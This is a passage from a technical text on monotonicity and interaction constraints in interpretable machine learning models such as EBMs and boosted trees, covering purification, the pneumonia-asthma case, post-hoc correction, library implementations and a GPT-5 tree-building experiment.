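Even with constrained interactions, a boosted model is a set of trees that someone has to turn into charts. Yang and colleagues (2024) do this leaf by leaf. If the path to a leaf uses only debt, they add the leaf's value to the debt curve. If the path uses debt and missed payments, they add it to the surface for that pair. Together, the curves and surfaces give exactly the same predictions as the trees.

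These first charts can mislead. The simplest interaction is x₁ × x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. For example, a model of this kind might add one point to the risk score only for borrowers with both high debt (x₁ = 1) and a missed payment (x₂ = 1). If a single leaf adds that point, its path uses both features, so the whole point goes to the two-feature surface and both single-feature curves are flat. Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that debt has no effect.

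A further step, called purification, moves any effect that one feature can explain alone from the surface to that feature's curve. Suppose half of the borrowers have high debt, half have missed a payment, and the two features are independent. The surface then averages 0.5 among borrowers with high debt and 0 among the others. Moving these averages to the debt curve leaves a surface of −0.5 for high-debt borrowers without a missed payment, 0.5 for high-debt borrowers with one, and 0 for everyone else. This remaining surface averages −0.25 among borrowers without a missed payment and 0.25 among those with one, and these averages move to the missed-payment curve. Finally, the debt curve's average value, 0.25, becomes the constant.

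| High debt | Missed payment | Constant | Debt curve | Missed-payment curve | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The total never falls when either feature rises, so the model is monotone in both, but the interaction isn't. High debt lowers the interaction from +0.25 to −0.25 for borrowers without a missed payment and raises it from −0.25 to +0.25 for those with one. Any pure interaction between independent features behaves like this, because purification makes it average zero at each level of debt. If more debt raises it for some borrowers, it must fall for others.

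A heat map in which risk seems to fall with debt is therefore not evidence that the model breaks a monotonicity constraint. To check the direction, an analyst has to add the debt curve to every surface that includes debt. This is easy with one surface, but with six the analyst has to search for the worst combination of values for the six other features, which nobody can do by eye. In a purely additive model, the analyst only has to check the debt curve.

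### A monotone model with pairs

The original EBM had no built-in way to require a direction, and its separate stages made one hard to add, because a constraint on debt has to hold for the sum of a curve and several surfaces. Microsoft's software has since gained an option for monotonicity constraints. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues started from XGBoost instead, since it can restrict directions and pairs at the same time, and produced the charts afterwards. Their method, monotone GAMI-Tree, has four steps:

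1. Filter: fit the curves alone and use the remaining errors to choose the most promising pairs, with FAST or a more flexible screen.
2. Fit: train XGBoost with the monotonicity constraints, allowing only the chosen pairs to interact.
3. Parse: go through the leaves and assign each one to a curve or a surface.
4. Purify: fit two curves to the values of each surface, subtract them from the surface, and add them to the curves of the two features.

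The last two steps leave every prediction as it was, so the finished model obeys the required directions if the XGBoost model did.

They compared this method with an unconstrained EBM on simulated data, with 15,000 cases for each problem. The true function increased in every feature. In one version it was a sum of four curves, and in the other it was max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ + x₄ + x₃x₄, with all features between −1 and 1. The table gives the test results. Lower root mean squared error and higher AUC are better.

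| True function | Outcome | Measure | Monotone GAMI-Tree | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four curves | Number | Typical error | 1.984 | 1.985 |
| Four curves | Yes or no | AUC | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| With interactions | Number | Typical error | 2.013 | 2.015 |
| With interactions | Yes or no | AUC | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Monotonicity did not reduce accuracy here, but the true functions were monotone, and Hu and colleagues accept that it could reduce accuracy when they are not. The test is also weak, because each figure comes from a single run and most of the variation in the numerical outcomes was random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A model that ignored every feature would have had a typical error of about 2.11 on the first problem, which left little room for the two methods to differ.

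The fitted shapes differed more. The EBM's predictions dipped in places where the true function only rises, more often with yes-or-no outcomes. The monotone model's predictions never dipped, although they rose in abrupt jumps. Its separate curves did dip slightly. With independent features, the exact curves of a monotone model have to be monotone, so Hu and colleagues attribute the dips to the approximation in the last step. With correlated features, even the exact curves may dip. Hu and colleagues leave open whether to force the curve of a monotone feature to be monotone as well. This matters in practice because a supervisor who sees a dip in the debt curve will ask about it. The correct answer is that the surfaces make up for the dip, but this is hard to confirm by looking at them.

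### Probabilities and log-odds

A ban on interactions applies to only one scale. As an earlier example showed, a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions in probabilities. If a missed payment adds 1 to every borrower's log-odds of default, it raises the predicted probability from 1.8% to 4.7% for a borrower whose log-odds start at −4, but from 50% to 73% for one whose log-odds start at 0, an increase almost eight times as large. A lender that sets interest rates by expected losses uses probabilities, so the features interact in the rates its customers are charged.

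Conversely, effects that are additive in probability can require an interaction in log-odds. Suppose 5% of ordinary borrowers default, and high debt and a missed payment each add 10 percentage points, so the default rate is 25% for borrowers with both. A model that is additive in log-odds and correct for the other three groups would predict 37% for these borrowers, so it needs an interaction to get their rate right. Forbidding interactions can also make it impossible to obey some sensible rules about which of two features should count for more.

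The choice of scale affects which pairs a screening method finds. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is usually the outcome minus the predicted probability p, which is on the probability scale. Because model builders usually define interactions in log-odds, Hu, Aramideh and colleagues divide each error by p(1 − p) before screening. This multiplies the error by 4 when p is 50% and by about 51 when p is 2%.

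### Correlated features and changing populations

When two features move together, separate curves can imitate an interaction between them. Hu, Nair and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If the two features are nearly equal, then x₁x₂ is nearly x₁², which is a curve in one feature. More exactly,

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The first two terms are separate curves, and the last is tiny when the features are close. If the features differ by 0.1, the sum of the curves is only 0.005 away from the product. An additive model can learn most of a forbidden interaction this way and still pass any test for interactions. Its predictions are far off for the unusual person whose features differ widely. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the product is 0, but the two curves add up to 0.5.

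A permitted pair of features can also substitute for a forbidden one. Lou and colleagues simulated data in which one feature had a correlation of 0.95 with a member of a truly interacting pair. FAST could select a false pair that contained the correlated feature. The false pair's contribution shrank quickly during fitting because the true pair was also in the model and explained the data better. If a user had forbidden the true pair, the model would have had no better pair to replace the false one. Forbidding an interaction between debt and age may therefore achieve little if debt can still interact with years of employment, which is correlated with age.

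The charts also depend on who is in the data. Purification takes averages over each surface, and Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a version that weights those averages by how common each combination of values is. In the example with high debt and missed payments, half of the borrowers had missed a payment, and the debt curve rose by 0.5, from −0.25 to +0.25. If only one borrower in ten had missed a payment, the same model's debt curve would rise by 0.1. A bank that redraws its charts after moving to safer customers could therefore see the apparent effect of debt shrink by four-fifths even though the model had not changed. This can't happen with a purely additive model, because a new population only shifts each curve up or down without changing its shape.

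## The case for fitting freely and correcting afterwards

A developer can also fit a model without constraints, look for curves that make no sense, find their causes, and correct them. Supporters of this approach regard a strange curve as information about the data. They worry that a constraint imposed beforehand removes this warning without fixing the problem behind it. In the keynote talk *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) imagined a medical model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, and insisted that it was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

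### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project tried several kinds of machine learning to predict pneumonia patients' chances of dying. The aim was to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results. But the researchers decided against using the networks on patients.

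Caruana and colleagues report that another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of the prediction, it would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

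The researchers could have repaired the networks for asthma, for instance by dropping that feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could see and change.

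Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with selected pairs, the kind of model an EBM produces, to one of the project's data sets, which had 46 features and 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. It also matched the best of the old neural networks, according to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The differences are small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as the others on these data.

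The asthma pattern was easy to see in the new model's charts. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average score.

The charts also revealed problems that the original study had not recognized. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the rate was recorded as zero, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered normal rates that way.

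### What a constraint would have hidden

Suppose doctors had required in advance that asthma never lower the predicted risk. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the data, the best fit the constraint allows would probably give asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as similar patients without asthma. That would be safer than the original pattern and about as good as deleting the term, but it would still understate the danger of sending an asthmatic patient home. The data can't supply the right figure because most of these patients received intensive care, so an expert who redraws the curve needs another source for it.

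With the constraint in place, a developer might have concluded from the flat line that asthma doesn't matter. Nobody would have had a reason to ask which other patients were being treated faster. A thorough list of monotonicity constraints might have covered lung disease and chest pain, since few doctors would expect either to protect a patient. But no such list would have exposed the heart-rate problem, because very low and very high rates are both dangerous, which leaves no single direction to constrain.

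Other strange shapes carry no such information. The pneumonia model's risk curve for age drops after 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to overfitting, since very few patients were over 95. A constraint on age would have removed that drop without hiding anything of interest. The argument for fitting freely is therefore strongest where the records reflect decisions that people made about the cases, as hospital records do.

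### How a correlated feature can empty a constraint

A constraint on asthma alone might not even have removed the pattern. The data also recorded wheezing, which the model could have used as a partial substitute. In the extreme case, a feature B is an exact copy of a feature A, and the developer constrains only A. The model can then be

f(A, B) = g(B)

for any curve g. This function doesn't change when A rises alone, so it satisfies the constraint. But A and B are equal in every real case, so the prediction is always g(A), including any dip in g. If A is the debt ratio in the earlier loan model, predicted risk still falls from 16% to 13% as a real applicant's debt goes from 40% to 50% of income. A test that raises A and holds B fixed finds a flat line.

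Strong correlation has nearly the same effect. Suppose A and B are measured in standard deviations, and the data contain an unwanted effect that lowers the prediction by 1 point for each unit of A. If A and B have a correlation of 0.95 and the constraint rules out a negative slope on A, the best straight-line substitute is a slope of −0.95 on B. People who are one unit higher on A are on average 0.95 units higher on B, so their predictions are still 0.90 points lower on average, and the constraint removes only about a tenth of the effect. With a correlation of 0.5, it would remove three quarters.

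In *Monotone models*, a thread on the public issue tracker for Microsoft's EBM software, Garve asked the developers to add monotonicity constraints. The developers hesitated because they had noticed that models tend to get around such constraints by using correlated features. Caruana, who works on the software, gave the example of two copies of a feature and added that the problem affects every learning method, though it is easier to see in an interpretable one. Some users were unconvinced, and one replied that checking for correlated features is a routine part of preparing data and that an expert who sets the constraint directions should know which features are correlated.

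InterpretML now lets users impose monotonicity either during or after fitting. Its documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* generally recommends doing so afterwards, because boosting may compensate for a constraint on one feature by using a correlated one, which can obscure violations. When the developers closed the thread, they made exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where the modeler is certain that the true relationship is monotone, as in some physical systems.

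### Putting a curve back in order

The usual way to correct a curve is isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. As *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) sets it out, the method takes values y₁, …, yₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ and chooses new values f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ that minimize

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)².

A simple procedure solves this exactly. It moves along the curve from left to right, and whenever a value is lower than the previous one, it replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the value before the pair, it averages all three, and so on. The values 1, 3, 2, 4 become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4. Values that are already in order stay as they are, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the correction as minimally invasive for that reason.

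The code the developers posted in Garve's thread weights each part of the curve by the number of training cases there. Suppose 270 borrowers had debt ratios near 40% and 30 had ratios near 50%. Pooling their predicted risks of 16% and 13% gives 15.7% for both groups, so the smaller group's prediction changes much more than the larger group's. This is sensible if the dip is noise, but if the larger group's prediction is wrong, the correction spreads the error to the smaller group. A user in the thread also noted that when the curve has a large downward step, nothing in it indicates which side of the step is wrong.

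Isotonic regression also can't reverse a pattern like the one for asthma. If a whole curve slopes down and the analyst asks for an increasing one, the regression pools every value and the curve becomes flat. The software can set the direction automatically by checking whether the existing curve mostly rises or falls. If the curve slopes the wrong way throughout, this method would select the wrong direction and leave the curve unchanged.

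Correlated features also cause trouble when the correction comes after fitting. Garve fitted an EBM to data with a duplicated column and found that the two copies shared the effect equally. If the full effect is 1, 3, 2, 4, each copy's curve is 0.5, 1.5, 1, 2. Correcting only the first copy gives 0.5, 1.25, 1.25, 2, so the total becomes 1, 2.75, 2.25, 4 and half of the dip remains. The advantage over a constraint during training is that the second copy's curve has not changed to compensate for the correction, so an analyst can still find its original dip.

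Correcting a feature's curve may not make the model monotone in that feature if it also appears in interactions. Suppose the debt curve is now 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, but a surface for debt and missed payments adds 0, 0, −1, 0 for borrowers who have missed a payment. Their total is 1, 2.5, 1.5, 4, which falls between the second and third debt levels. InterpretML's function changes only the curve, so according to its documentation, users who need the whole model to be monotone in a feature should exclude every pair that contains it. This sacrifices little accuracy when the pairs add little, as in the Taiwanese credit data, but much more when they matter as much as they did for bicycle rentals.

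### Testing a finished model

Many models have no curves to inspect, but anyone who can query one can still search for pairs of inputs that violate the required direction. Random search works badly when violations are rare. If one comparison in 10,000 is in the wrong order, 1,000 random comparisons will miss every violation about 90% of the time.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* describes a more directed search. The method queries the model on many inputs, mostly random ones, and trains a decision tree to predict its outputs. A tree is easy to translate into logical formulas, so a program called a solver can determine whether the tree breaks the required direction and, if so, produce a pair of inputs that shows it. The method then tests that pair, and variations on it, on the real model. If none of them is a violation there, the method adds the model's outputs to the training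 data, trains a better tree, and searches again.

Sharma and Wehrheim, who developed the method, tested it on 90 models trained with nine algorithms on ten data sets. Their method found violations in 68 models, while two kinds of random testing found them in 58 and 42. Two of the 68 came from LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, even though they had been trained with monotonicity constraints. But random testing also found violations in nine models where their method had found none, all trained on one of two data sets that were hard for the algorithms to learn. A violation is conclusive because anyone can check the pair, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out violations among the pairs it didn't test.

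### Adjusting predictions with a statistical guarantee

*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) proposes a correction for users who can't retrain a model or see inside it. The method replaces each prediction with an interval and widens the intervals until few comparisons are clearly in the wrong order.

For a loan model, the method takes an applicant who was not in the training data and replaces their debt ratio with one drawn at random from the data. The comparison fails if the interval for the higher ratio lies entirely below the interval for the lower one. If the model predicts 16% at the lower ratio and 13% at the higher one, adding 1.5 points on each side gives intervals that meet at 14.5%, so the comparison passes.

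In conformal risk control, the user chooses an acceptable failure rate, α. The method then finds the smallest widening that meets this rate on the held-out cases, after adding one imaginary failure as a safety margin. With 999 cases and α = 5%, it allows 49 failures, since 49 + 1 is 5% of 1,000. This guarantees that a new case from the same population fails with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the model is.

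Overman and colleagues also want to show that some monotone curve fits inside the intervals for most cases. They prove that the chance that this fails for more than a share ε of cases is at most α/ρ(ε), where ρ(ε) is the rate at which the random comparison detects a fault of that size. They give ε² as a lower bound for ρ(ε). Using that value, the bound on the chance of failure is still loose, at 25% when α = 1% and ε = 20%.

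The figure of ε² is also too optimistic. Suppose a feature has 100 equally common values and the predictions, which ought to rise, are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. Half of them would have to change to put the list in order, so the ε² figure implies that random comparisons should fail at least about a quarter of the time. But they fail only 1% of the time, because each value is out of order with only one other. With α = 5%, the method would accept this model without widening anything. The guarantee about random comparisons still holds, but it doesn't rule out many small reversals. It also applies to the intervals, whereas an applicant receives a single score.

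Overman and colleagues get single predictions by tilting the model's output. For a feature that should raise the prediction, they subtract a little at low values and add a little at high ones. They compared the result with an unconstrained XGBoost model and with one constrained during training. The table gives the average squared error on test data (lower is better).

| Data | Constrained feature | Unconstrained | Adjusted, α = 10% | Adjusted, α = 1% | Constrained in training |
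|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | Exhaust vacuum (decreasing) | 10.19 | 10.47 | 14.46 | 16.21 |
| Age of abalone | Shell weight (increasing) | 5.41 | 5.46 | 6.67 | 5.45 |
| Strength of concrete | Cement (increasing) | 24.15 | 24.18 | 25.45 | 22.44 |

The adjustment did better on the power plant data, the constraint did better on the concrete data, and the abalone result depends on how strict α is. These comparisons aren't quite like for like, because the constrained models were trained on 85% of each data set and the unconstrained ones on 70%, which may explain part of the gain for concrete. More importantly, a gentle tilt can leave a steep dip in place, so the adjusted predictions may still violate monotonicity. The low errors in the adjusted columns therefore don't show that a model can be monotonic everywhere and still be that accurate.

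Overman and colleagues also give a reason to expect that some correction will always be necessary. They analyze a simplified neural network trained on data in which a biased error hides a monotone relationship. With plenty of data, a small network learns only the simpler, correct relationship, but a large one also learns the bias, and more data doesn't help.

### Constraining related features together

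Supporters of constraints answer the problem of copies by constraining every related feature, so that a joint rise in A and B can't lower the prediction. Caruana conceded in Garve's thread that constraints during training are the best choice for someone who needs a direction for every feature, as one user in a regulated industry did. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* reports surveying clinicians about the expected directions and imposing them together on a model of survival after prostate cancer treatment, without a loss of performance. As with the late fees, this works only if the developer thinks of every substitute. Some substitutes may also have no agreed direction, and the model can still use those when the others are constrained.

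Correction after training can also reduce accuracy. The other curves were fitted alongside the original debt curve, and they don't change when someone flattens it afterwards, whereas they can adjust to a constraint imposed during training. Yang and colleagues (2024) warn that later adjustments may introduce bias and worsen predictions. When they constrained two features of a simulated credit model during training, its AUC stayed at about 0.754. That experiment didn't include a model corrected afterwards, so it doesn't show that correction would have been less accurate.

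The more serious weakness of later correction is that someone has to notice the fault. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and they presented only the six most important terms for each of three patients. In a model of that size, reviewers could easily miss a reversed curve that affects a few unusual patients, whereas a monotonicity constraint on that feature would prevent the reversal without anyone having to find it.

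A developer can use both methods. Fitting freely first and investigating each strange curve would have uncovered the role of intensive care in the pneumonia data. Constraining asthma and its substitutes in the final model would then have prevented the reversal from returning each time the hospital retrained the model. Neither step would have revealed how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic patient who is sent home.

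## Whether boosted trees obey a required direction everywhere

Even if the final model is constrained, a reversal can return unless the training software enforces the required direction for every input. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for boosted trees, offer monotonicity constraints. For numerical features and a single output score, XGBoost's training steps are enough to prove that the direction holds everywhere.

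### How XGBoost builds a monotone tree

Suppose a lender requires that predicted risk never fall as debt rises. XGBoost grows each tree by trying many splits and keeping the one that reduces the error most. To judge a split, it calculates a value for each of the two new leaves. When the error is a squared difference, a leaf's value is S/(n + λ), where S is the sum of its remaining errors, n is the number of cases in it, and λ is a constant that shrinks the values of small leaves toward zero.

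XGBoost rejects a split on debt if the low-debt leaf would get the higher value. In the loan model, it would reject a split at 45% that put the 40% group at 16% and the 50% group at 13%, and take the best remaining split instead. The faster versions of the algorithm try only a limited number of cut points per feature. According to XGBoost's documentation, a constraint may eliminate all of them and leave the tree shallower than necessary. Allowing more cut points reduces the problem.

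This rejection rule isn't sufficient, although Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the constraint by it alone. Suppose the first split gives low-debt borrowers an average value of 1 and high-debt borrowers a value of 3. The next split divides the low-debt borrowers by payment record, giving 3.4 to the 20% who have missed a payment and 0.4 to the rest. The rule doesn't apply to this split because it isn't on debt. A low-debt borrower who has missed a payment would now drop from 3.4 to 3 by moving into the high-debt group.

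XGBoost prevents this by passing limits down the tree. After a split on debt, it takes the midpoint of the two values, here 2. The midpoint becomes a ceiling for every later leaf on the low-debt side and a floor for those on the high-debt side. Later splits on any feature inherit these limits, and another split on debt tightens them. When the best-fitting value falls outside the limits, XGBoost uses the nearest permitted value, so the 3.4 becomes 2.

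To see that the resulting tree is monotone, take two borrowers who differ only in debt and follow them down from the top. A split on any other feature sends both the same way. If no split on debt separates them, they reach the same leaf and get the same value. If one does, the borrower with less debt goes to the side with ceiling m and the other goes to the side with floor m, so

T(x, z) ≤ m ≤ T(x, z + d).

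The full model is a weighted sum of trees, f = w₁T₁ + … + w_K T_K, with positive weights. Therefore

f(x, z + d) − f(x, z) = Σ wₖ [Tₖ(x, z + d) − Tₖ(x, z)].

No bracket is negative, so the sum isn't either, and converting the score to a probability keeps the order.

A proof about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it. A programming error, perhaps since corrected, could explain why two constrained LightGBM models failed Sharma and Wehrheim's tests in 2020. H2O's modeling libraries can check whether the prediction at each split lies between the predictions of the two branches below it, but this check is off by default, according to the documentation page *monotone_constraints*.

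### Room lost at the midpoint

The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. Suppose that, in the same tree, low-debt borrowers with a missed payment should get 2.6 and the other low-debt borrowers 0.6. XGBoost cuts the 2.6 to 2, even though 2.6 would not violate the constraint if the high-debt leaf stays at 3.

Later trees can't simply add the missing 0.6. If a tree added it for low-debt borrowers with a missed payment, and nothing for similar borrowers with high debt, its output would fall as debt rises. XGBoost doesn't allow this because it requires every tree to be monotone, although the lender needs only the total to be. The damage is usually limited, because each tree contributes a small part of the score and later trees can split on missed payments before debt.

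LightGBM used the same midpoint rule when *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) proposed two replacements. LightGBM's *Parameters* page now lists the midpoint rule and its two replacements as basic, intermediate and advanced. Basic is still the default, although the page warns that it "over-constrains the predictions".

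The intermediate method uses the actual value on the other side of the split as the limit. The low-debt side then has a ceiling of 3, which allows the 2.6, and the floor for later leaves on the high-debt side becomes 2.6 instead of the 2 set by the midpoint rule. After each new split, the program goes back up the tree. Wherever it meets a split on a constrained feature, it checks the opposite branch and tightens the limits there if necessary. The branch that grows first can therefore narrow the range of values left for the other.

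Even this can be too strict, because a single ceiling applies to the whole leaf. Auguste and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a map, where predictions must not fall from left to right but may vary from top to bottom. The first split gives predictions of 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The second splits the right side, giving 0.5 at the top and 0.8 at the bottom. Some points at the bottom left have a true value of 0.7.

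| Method | Ceiling for the bottom-left points | Value they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.45 (midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6) | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 (lowest value on the right) | 0.5 |
| Advanced | 0.8 (value directly to their right) | 0.7 |

All else equal, a point at the bottom left is comparable only with other points at the bottom, so the 0.5 at the top right is irrelevant to it. The advanced method accounts for this by keeping separate limits for different parts of a leaf. This can double the training time in the worst cases, while the intermediate method takes about as long as the basic one.

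Auguste and colleagues also noticed that a split on a constrained feature near the top of a tree restricts many leaves below it, and that the program doesn't account for this when choosing the split. They therefore reduce the calculated benefit of such splits at the upper levels. With their penalty set to 2, the top two levels can't use constrained features at all, and splits on those features count for half their calculated benefit at the third level and three quarters at the fourth. LightGBM includes this penalty, but it is off by default.

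They tested these changes on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year and requiring the prediction to rise with age, education and weekly hours. Compared with the midpoint rule, their best combination reduced the prediction error by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at the point where the models performed best. According to LightGBM's documentation, each step up should bring a significant improvement, but this experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. However, the trees had at most 32 leaves, and the limits could do more harm in larger trees.

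CatBoost uses a different method. Its standard trees are symmetric, meaning that every branch at a given level applies the same test, so three tests produce eight leaves. Koklev explains that CatBoost also shrinks the model and adjusts leaf values in each round. The shrinking factor is 1 minus the product of a shrink rate and the learning rate. With values of 0.2 and 0.1, CatBoost multiplies the model built so far by 0.98 before continuing. The default shrink rate depends on whether the user has set any directions.

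Shrinking the whole model can't enforce a direction by itself, since multiplying a curve by a positive number leaves every dip in place. The program must also put the leaf values of each new tree in order. Shrinking probably helps when the early trees make risk rise too steeply with debt, because it can reduce the excess, which no later monotone tree can do.

### Categories, missing values and linear leaves

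All of these methods compare a lower value of a feature with a higher one, so they don't work for a feature like loan purpose, whose values have no order. CatBoost and H2O's libraries accept directions only for numerical features, and LightGBM can't constrain a feature that the user has declared categorical.

A developer can get around this by replacing categories with numbers, but the software then enforces whatever order the numbers have. If a program numbers the lengths of a borrower's employment alphabetically, "10+ years" falls between "1 year" and "2 years". A constraint that risk must not rise with length of employment would force the model to predict at least as much risk for people with ten or more years in a job as for those with two. The model would still pass every test of monotonicity on the numbers. Koklev therefore checks that the numerical order of each constrained feature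 matches its economic meaning.

A missing value has no place in the order. Boosted-tree libraries usually send all cases with a missing value to the same side of a split, choosing the side that fits the training data better. If past borrowers who left the debt question blank mostly repaid, a blank will often go to the low-debt side. An applicant with a debt ratio of 55% could then lower the predicted risk by not answering, even though the constraint holds for every pair of actual ratios.

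This advantage is limited because, in each tree, a blank reaches a leaf that some possible debt ratio would also reach. The application's total score therefore lies between the scores it would get with the lowest and highest possible ratios. A lender can remove the advantage by refusing incomplete applications or treating a blank as the highest possible ratio. Treating it as an average ratio would still let the most indebted applicants gain by leaving it out.

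LightGBM also has an option to treat every zero as missing, which suits data where a zero means that nothing was recorded. But if the feature is the number of missed payments, zero is the best possible record, and the option excludes borrowers with that record from the ordering that the constraint enforces. The model may then rate someone with no missed payments as riskier than someone with one.

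Other settings can weaken the constraint or make it unavailable. LightGBM can fit a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. According to its documentation, it then enforces the required directions when choosing splits but not when fitting the formulas, so predictions can slope the wrong way inside a leaf. XGBoost's linear model, which is planned for removal (XGBoost, 2026), doesn't support monotonicity constraints.

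### Features calculated from a constrained feature

Developers often add features calculated from others, such as a debt-to-income ratio from monthly debt payments and monthly income. Monotonicity in payments is defined with the ratio held fixed, but a real borrower's ratio changes when their payments change and their income stays the same.

Suppose a model adds 1 point of risk for every $100 of payments, as the constraint on payments allows, but subtracts 0.5 points for every percentage point of the ratio, which is unconstrained. The table shows the effect of raising payments from $1,000 to $1,200.

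| Monthly income | Ratio before | Ratio after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 25% | 30% | −2.5 | −3 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 12% | 5 | 6 |

The extra debt raises the richer borrower's predicted risk and lowers the poorer borrower's. This is a variant of the problem with copied features that Caruana raised in Garve's thread, and it is harder to notice because the ratio also depends on income. Constraining the ratio as well removes the problem, because more debt raises both features when income is fixed.

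Someone who calculates a few ratios by hand can constrain each one, but this is impractical when software generates hundreds of features. H2O therefore instructs users of Driverless AI, its automated model-building product, to turn off features that combine several others if they want a monotone result. Users must also keep numerical features in their original form and stop the program from turning numbers into categories. If the program predicts a transformed outcome, such as the logarithm of a price, the transformation must also preserve order. Constraining the final boosted-tree model does not cover any of these steps.

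### When there are more than two outcomes

A model that predicts one of several classes usually calculates a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. By default, XGBoost grows a separate tree for each class in every round (XGBoost, 2026). If those trees are required to rise with a feature, every score rises with it, but the probabilities can't all rise because they must still add up to 100%.

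Suppose a lender sorts troubled loans into "late" and "defaulted", and their scores are x and 3x, where x is some measure of debt. The usual conversion divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so

P(late) = eˣ / (eˣ + e³ˣ) = 1 / (1 + e²ˣ).

| x | Score for late | Score for defaulted | Probability of late | Probability of defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
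| 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2% | 98% |

Both scores rise, but the probability of "late" falls sharply. In general, a class becomes more likely only if its score rises faster than the average score, with each class weighted by its current probability. The probabilities always total 100%, so no software could make them all rise with debt.

XGBoost can also build a single tree for all classes, with a list of values in each leaf. Its February release notes, *3.2.0 (2026 Feb 09)*, listed monotonicity constraints as unsupported for such trees because they "are not defined when the output is a vector". Version 3.4.0, from August, applies the required direction to each class's score separately. If a split puts the two leaves in the wrong order for one class, the program gives both leaves the same value for that class and can still separate the others. The scores are then monotone, but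 a class's probability can still fall as its score rises. The release notes for *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* still describe these trees as experimental.

H2O's general libraries avoid the misunderstanding by allowing constraints only for yes-or-no and certain numerical outcomes. When the classes have a natural order, such as paid on time, late and defaulted, a lender can fit one yes-or-no model for "late or worse" and another for "defaulted", and constrain both so that each probability obeys the required direction. Because the models are fitted separately, the lender would still have to check that the probability of "defaulted" never exceeds that of "late or worse".

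### Asking for a direction instead of enforcing it

A language model can also build a decision tree, and a user can ask it to make the tree follow required directions. Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Trees*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5. The model could write and run code to study the training data, fit trees, and cut or replace branches, and it had up to 20 rounds to improve the result. The finished tree made predictions without the language model.

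In the prompt, the researchers gave GPT-5 the features, their directions and the formula for the compliance score, and told it to maximize the score. They calculated the score by taking 100 test cases, varying a constrained feature over 100 sampled values in each, and looking for any step in the wrong direction. The score is (B − A)/(B + A), where B is the number of cases with no violation and A is the number with at least one. A score of 1 means every case complied, and 0 means half did. When there were several constrained features, they averaged the scores.

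They compared GPT-5's trees with ordinary decision trees and with LightGBM models that had built-in constraints.

| Data | Compliance, ordinary tree | Compliance, GPT-5 | Accuracy measure | Ordinary tree | GPT-5 | One constrained LightGBM tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 1.00 | AUC | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending | 0.45 | 1.00 | AUC | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Blog comments | 0.74 | 0.99 | Typical error | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
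| Loan default | 0.00 | 1.00 | AUC | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The LightGBM models scored 1.00 on all four data sets. GPT-5's trees came very close, and their 0.99 on blog comments means about one case in 200 had a violation. For loan default, the ordinary tree broke a required direction in half of the cases, so trees didn't comply automatically there. But the experiment didn't include trees that GPT-5 built without being asked for monotonicity, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the request. GPT-5 might have built simple, sensible trees anyway.

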